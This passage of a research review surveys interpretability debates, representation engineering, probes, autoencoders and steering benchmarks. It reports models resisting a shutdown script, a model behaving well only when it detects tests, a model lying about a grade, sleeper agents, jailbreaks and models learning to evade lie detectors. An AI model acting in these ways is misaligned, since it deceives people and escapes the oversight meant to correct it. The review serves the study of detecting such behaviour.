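Existing explanations fell far short of that. Nanda considered the best example to be an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text. When researchers restricted the head to this job, called copy suppression, they recovered 77% of its effect. With a more specific account of how the head chooses what to suppress, they recovered only 30 to 40%. Shlegeris didn't consider that a complete explanation, and said that safety might require "many nines of reliability". He guessed that replacing induction heads with a program that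 does strict induction would recover 10 to 20%. Greenblatt said this fitted their earlier experiments.

Nanda found the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compelling, but he doubted that explanations had to reach 99%. He thought the important differences between the two models might be concentrated in a few places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. The test itself might also cause some of the lost performance, because changing one part of a network can disrupt others that depend on it, even if the explanation is good. Shlegeris saw no reason to suspect the test before the explanation. Nanda thought that explaining an important part of a model, or just the gist, could still be useful. He was pessimistic about enumerative safety, however, which he expected to require something like 99.9%.

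The invented example partly supports both of them. It shows that an explanation can score high and still miss the dangerous abilities. An explanation with a low score may still be useful if it happens to cover the one behavior that matters, but someone would have to show that with a practical test.

In the comments, Sam Marks suggested a case where a partial explanation might be enough. A model might have one feature for "this is true" and another for "humans believe this". The two features agree on any statements that people can label, so a classifier trained on those labels might learn either one. Researchers could tell them apart with a rough idea of how the model computes each, because the second should depend on social reasoning. Greenblatt worried that researchers would instead find something like 30,000 features that all look a bit like truth, with no clear boundaries between them.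 This worry is reasonable because features split in larger dictionaries.

### Ruling out deception is harder than finding it

Greenblatt thought that even much better mechanistic interpretability could not give strong evidence that a model isn't scheming. If an explanation leaves out part of the model, the scheming could be in that part. If it covers everything, it will be an enormous program, and people might understand every piece without foreseeing how the pieces interact. He doubted that such evidence would ever shift his odds by more than a factor of ten. A shift that large would be valuable but far from proof, since it would lower a 20% estimate that a model is deceptive to about 2.4%.

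Showing that a model is deceptive could be much easier than showing that it isn't. If researchers understood the model well enough to construct a situation in which it tries to seize power, that one case would be strong evidence.

It is also hard to find out whether the tools work, because researchers would have to test them on models deliberately made deceptive. Shlegeris pointed out that if the people building these models are limited to simple training methods, the deception may be easier to detect than deception that arises naturally. But if they can use any method, they can design the model to defeat even tools that would have caught a naturally deceptive model.

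### An attempt to explain how a model remembers facts

Later that month, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reported a serious attempt at the bottom-up approach in *Fact Finding*. They tried to work out how the language model Pythia 2.8B maps an athlete's name to a sport. They used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football.

The team explained the process in outline. Early attention layers combine the tokens of a name such as "Michael Jordan", and five MLP layers then turn the combined name into a vector from which a simple classifier can read the athlete's sport. These five layers were enough to get the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of names. But the team could not explain how the neurons in those layers produce the vector.

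One hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code and the later ones look up the code. If so, attempts to read the sport from the vector partway through should be no more accurate than chance, but the accuracy improved steadily from layer to layer. The researchers thought the hypothesis might still be partly true, but they found this very hard to confirm or refute and essentially gave up after six or seven person-months.

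The team was not very surprised, because there may be nothing more to understand. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone infer that George Brett played baseball. A network has to memorize such facts one by one, so it doesn't need meaningful intermediate steps. The team recommended treating these layers as a closed box and studying how later layers use the facts they output. They counted the result as evidence against trying to reverse-engineer everything in a model, but not against more selective work.

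If they are right, the 99% standard may be impossible to meet and partly unnecessary. Some of what a larger model adds is probably more memorized facts, and safety may not depend on knowing how the model stores them.

### How the forecasts fared

Segerie reviewed his own post around the start of 2025. He thought he had been basically wrong that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish. The success of sparse autoencoders had surprised him, and he admitted he had been too confident that nobody could list a model's features. He also said that calling auditing deception "out of reach" was a little too strong.

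But he stood by his main claim. He could not name any mechanistic technique that did a practical job better than ordinary methods, except on toy models. The first major studies of deception in AI had relied on prompting and observing behavior. He also gave a new argument against enumerative safety, based on "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when their input contains a particular trigger. He argued that an autoencoder trained on text that never contains the trigger won't reveal any feature for the deception.

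Segerie was assessing his own work, but a supporter of the field came to a similar view. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that he still had no success story in safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from the model's behavior, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped to explain or fix it. Potts expected behavioral testing to become less reliable as the stakes rose, so he favored a serious long-term investment in interpretability.

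By July 2025 Nanda had also stopped expecting interpretability to find deceptive AI reliably. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that month that he no longer saw a path to the deep and reliable understanding he had once hoped for, but that finding deception with medium reliability would still be incredibly helpful as one of several imperfect safeguards.

He described models that had interfered with a script that was going to shut them down, sometimes even after being told to allow it. His team read the models' written reasoning, which suggested that the models were confused about whether finishing their math problems mattered more than allowing the shutdown. When the team told them that allowing the shutdown took priority, they stopped resisting. The team never needed to look at the activations, much as Segerie would have predicted.

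In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for "pragmatic interpretability". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing a measurable task as a proxy for a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and using complicated ones only if those fail. The team had predicted, for instance, that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers. That prediction was mostly wrong, and the team reduced its work on autoencoders. It still considered them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

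The announcement's main example was an audit in which looking inside a model did help. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

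This counts against Segerie's broadest claim, because the behavioral tests had failed and the model's internals helped repair them. It fits Greenblatt's narrower view much better. Steering a model this way doesn't require explaining how it works, and autoencoders had not outperformed this method at the task. Greenblatt had also expected that revealing bad behavior, as the audit did, would be easier than ruling it out. Since the correction was only partial, the true rate could be higher than 8%.

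Other researchers have moved in the same direction. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper, argues that the field should judge explanations partly by what they enable people to do. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that researchers who study a model's internals could end up doing extra work while competing on practical tasks with people who skip it. The projects that survive would then be those that improve a score, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works.

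The post's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers admit that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the descriptions may include things that aren't there. If the method describes a model as thinking about being tested, researchers still need another way to check whether it was.

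## Representation engineering: reading and steering concepts directly

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on a direction for a single concept. Two years earlier, Zou, Phan and colleagues had argued in *Representation Engineering* (2023) that interpretability should work mainly at this level.

Zou and colleagues borrowed the idea of representation engineering from a dispute in neuroscience. One school explains thinking by tracing the connections between individual neurons, while another studies patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons and ignores most of the wiring. Zou and colleagues thought the first approach had explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones, and they expected mechanistic interpretability to have the same trouble. They also considered a purely circuit-based explanation incompatible with the fact that some networks keep working when researchers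 remove an entire layer. That conclusion is too strong, because a circuit with backup parts could survive the same damage.

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, later returned to the theme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers. He argued that people can't spell out how they make their own decisions, and that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for anyone to grasp.

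### From contrasting prompts to a direction

Zou and colleagues called their reading method linear artificial tomography, or LAT. To find a direction for honesty, they ran the model twice on each of a set of true statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They cut each statement off after every token and recorded the activations at that point. This gave them many pairs of vectors, each pair from the same words under the two different instructions.

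They then subtracted one vector in each pair from the other and applied PCA to the differences. The direction along which these vary most is the "reading vector" v. To score new text, they took the dot product of v with the model's activations. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough.

Before applying PCA, the researchers reversed the sign of every second difference. Suppose that the first coordinate of a vector represents honesty, the second represents something irrelevant, and two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). PCA normally starts by subtracting the average, here (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes the honesty component, so PCA would return the irrelevant direction. If the second difference is reversed to (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1), and subtracting it leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0). PCA then returns the honesty direction. It doesn't determine which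 end of that direction is the honest one, so the researchers still needed a few labeled examples to choose the sign, and also to choose the best layer.

The same vector can change the model's behavior. If R is the activation vector at some layer, the main options are:

- **Add or subtract the direction:** R′ = R ± v
- **Remove it:** R′ = R − (R·v / ‖v‖²) v

A reading vector shifts the model's activations in the same direction for every input. Zou and colleagues got stronger results with "contrast vectors", which they computed for each input by running it with two opposed prompts and subtracting the resulting activations. This takes more than three times as much computation. To avoid this, they also developed LoRRA, which fine-tunes a small set of extra weights until the model's activations on a neutral prompt match those shifted by the contrast vectors. Once the extra weights are merged into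 the model, it runs at its normal speed.

Alex Turner and colleagues had already developed a steering method called activation addition, or ActAdd, in a series of posts in 2023. It takes the difference between a model's activations for a single pair of prompts and adds it to the activations while the model runs. Zou and colleagues used a variant of ActAdd as a baseline.

### What the honesty experiments found

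The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to provoke common misconceptions. The standard scoring takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Zou and colleagues compared this with asking the model to rate each option's truthfulness in words, with reading a truthfulness direction, and with steering. The table shows the percentage of questions that three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat got right. The ranges show how results varied across three different sets of examples used to find the direction.

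| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Asking for a rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| Reading a direction (LAT) | 55.0–58.9 | 49.6–54.2 | 65.9–69.8 |
| Steering with ActAdd | 33.7 | 38.8 | not reported |
| Steering with a reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 | not reported |
| Steering with contrast vectors | 47.9 | 54.0 | not reported |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 | not reported |

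The main result was that contrast vectors raised the 13B model's TruthfulQA score by 18.1 points. Reading vectors and LoRRA gave smaller gains, but the team used an unrelated set of instructions for them, so those gains did not come from seeing TruthfulQA questions in advance. Telling the model to be truthful did not raise its standard score.

Zou and colleagues concluded that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and that many of their wrong answers are dishonest because they contradict what the models internally represent as true. The first conclusion has decent support, since three different sources of examples gave similar accuracy. The second is less secure. A model may assign a misconception high probability because people often write it, which isn't quite the same as asserting it. For the 70B model, asking for a rating closed almost three quarters of the gap between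 standard scoring and the best LAT result, so much of the hidden knowledge was available without examining the model's internals. For the 7B model, asking barely helped.

The team also built a lie detector by adding up the dishonesty scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. On new examples, the honesty direction could be used to identify whether the model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest more than 90% of the time. The researchers then tested the detector on a story about a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade of D−. The model first gave the true grade. When the user added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model reported a B+, and the detector responded more strongly.

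Steering had a smaller effect on how models act. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark has a model play text-based games and measures how often it seeks power or behaves immorally. Using LoRRA against both tendencies lowered the 7B model's power score from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5. Its game reward hardly changed, going from 19.5 to 19.4.

### Is the direction really about lying?

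Scott Alexander brought the honesty vector to a wider audience in *The Road To Honest AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Ryan Greenblatt replied in *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, arguing that the post considerably overstated what was new. He thought the natural comparison was with a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labeled activations. Probes were already extremely well known, and he expected them to read concepts about as well as LAT.

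The paper directly compares methods once, using LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and the concept of utility, or how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, was the most accurate at telling which of two scenarios was better, but adding its direction to the activations hardly changed what the model wrote. PCA did well at both reading and steering, and removing its direction damaged the model's judgments, which suggests that the model was using it. Subtracting the average activations for one class from those for the other was even simpler and worked best overall.

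The experiment gives little reason to prefer LAT to an ordinary probe for monitoring a model, and someone who wants to steer the model could use the difference in averages. Greenblatt cautioned that a single experiment is weak evidence about which method is best. He also thought that working without labels was a smaller advantage than it sounds, because the researcher still has to build a dataset that varies mainly along the desired concept. If the dataset varies mainly along something else, PCA will find that instead.

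His most interesting objection was that a direction that predicts lying might represent "there is lying in this text" rather than "I am about to lie". Adding that direction could make a model lie just as a prompt full of lies does, because the model continues the pattern.

Some of the paper's own results fit this reading. The lie detector responded to phrases in which the model only discussed what would happen if it lied. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and *Representation Engineering* says that this detector may not reliably track intent. A detector like this could falsely flag a model for discussing deception, and it might miss a model that is planning to deceive but hasn't written anything deceptive yet.

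Zou and colleagues argued that a direction is more trustworthy if it can also be used to control the model, because control shows causation and not just correlation. Greenblatt guessed that this was a moderate improvement at best. The paper gave no example in which an ordinary probe read a concept badly and the new method read it well.

The same disagreement came up in the LessWrong discussion *What's the theory of impact for activation vectors?* One participant hoped to use such directions to find out what a model believes, building on work by Collin Burns, who gave the model unlabeled pairs of contradictory statements and looked for the direction that separated them. The participant acknowledged that this direction might still represent Marks's "humans believe this" rather than "this is true". Burns answered that the search would leave only a few candidates, which researchers could then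 tell apart by other methods. A skeptic replied that steering was probably a weak way to check a classifier, and that testing directly whether the classifier works in new situations would be better.

### A probe or an autoencoder feature?

Greenblatt was still more hopeful about top-down methods than about reverse-engineering. In the December 2023 dialogue with colleagues, he argued that researchers could gain moderate confidence in a method by seeing it work in many circumstances, without a mechanistic account of why it works. This avoids his 99% problem, since a deception detector can work without an explanation of the rest of the model.

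Oliver Habryka, another participant, imagined asking a model an innocent question and seeing its neurons for murder and deception activate. The reply was that training a probe for those concepts would work better, and that an autoencoder would add something only if researchers also studied how its features connect. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, but said he would trust an autoencoder feature "somewhat more" if anyone could find one. He expected such a feature to be harder to find, because deception would probably split into many subtle features that blend into ordinary social reasoning.

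A reasonable argument for Nanda's preference was that a probe can use any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones. A classifier limited to a few interpretable features can use fewer accidental patterns, so it might do better on unfamiliar data.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of that argument. They trained classifiers to recognize when a user of Gemma 2 9B wants help with something harmful. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

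Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did significantly worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

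That is strong evidence against the argument in the case of this concept, but it doesn't show that the probe found a basic unit of the model's computation. Smith and colleagues noted that the model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept, in which case the probe was mixing many concepts and the autoencoder was working as intended.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have helped the probes, since they could otherwise have relied on them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, found that simple methods could spot such problems about as well. It also found that combining autoencoder classifiers with standard ones did not consistently beat combining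 standard methods alone.

A user's harmful request is easier to recognize than a model's own deception, because people can label the requests. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie was very surprised when Anthropic reported that simple probes could catch sleeper agents, but wanted to know whether the probes would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

A detector might also stop working once developers train against it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, found that penalizing a model whenever a lie detector catches it can make the model honest or teach it to evade the detector. Deception fell when three conditions held:

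- The detector caught a large share of lies.
- The training was "off-policy", meaning that the model learned from answers it had not just produced itself.
- A strong penalty kept the model close to its original behavior.

The last two conditions plausibly help because they make the model less likely to happen to find lies that the detector misses. Developers can therefore get some use from a lie detector in training, but can't assume that a low score afterwards means the model has stopped lying.

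### Does steering beat prompting?

In his August 2023 critique, Segerie wondered whether steering vectors could do much that prompt engineering couldn't, and he didn't see how anyone could use them reliably against deception. In the LessWrong discussion, one defender said there was good evidence that steering improves truthfulness and reduces sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and that these gains add to those from prompting and fine-tuning. Another compared steering to flipping a single switch in a program, arguing that fine-tuning changes many weights and may teach a model something unknown, while adding one vector teaches it nothing new. That argument depends on the vector having only one meaning. A skeptic replied that well-optimized training on human feedback was already a very strong way to get behavior that looks good to people.

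Segerie later decided he had been overconfident. One of his examples came from the company Sieve, which used autoencoder features to steer a model on a real programming task. The prompts often exceeded 10,000 tokens, and at that length even leading models of the time ignored some instructions. Steering reportedly had almost no effect on the model's responses to unrelated prompts.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, supported his original doubt. Wu, Arora and colleagues tested steering methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they generated 144 training examples. They asked the steered model to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept. Another language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction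 and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent response that mentioned the bridge constantly but ignored the instruction got zero.

Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Among methods based on the model's internals, only a new one from Wu and colleagues came close. It uses labeled examples to train a single direction for both detecting and steering. Autoencoders did worse than the simple difference in averages. They also fell behind at detecting whether a concept was present in a text, where the difference in averages was among the best methods.

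This result counted against autoencoders and also against most top-down steering, since the comparison included LAT. It seems to conflict with the TruthfulQA results, where steering helped and prompting did not, but the tasks were very different. A model will readily mention a bridge when asked, so steering can add little. Steering is more useful when asking the model doesn't work or can't be trusted, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

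Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated autoencoders. When they used labeled data to choose and describe the features, autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning. This suggests that much of the earlier failure came from picking the wrong features or relying on poor descriptions. But a researcher who has labeled examples of a concept can also compute a direction from them without training an autoencoder. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that steering may work without keeping the number of active features very small.
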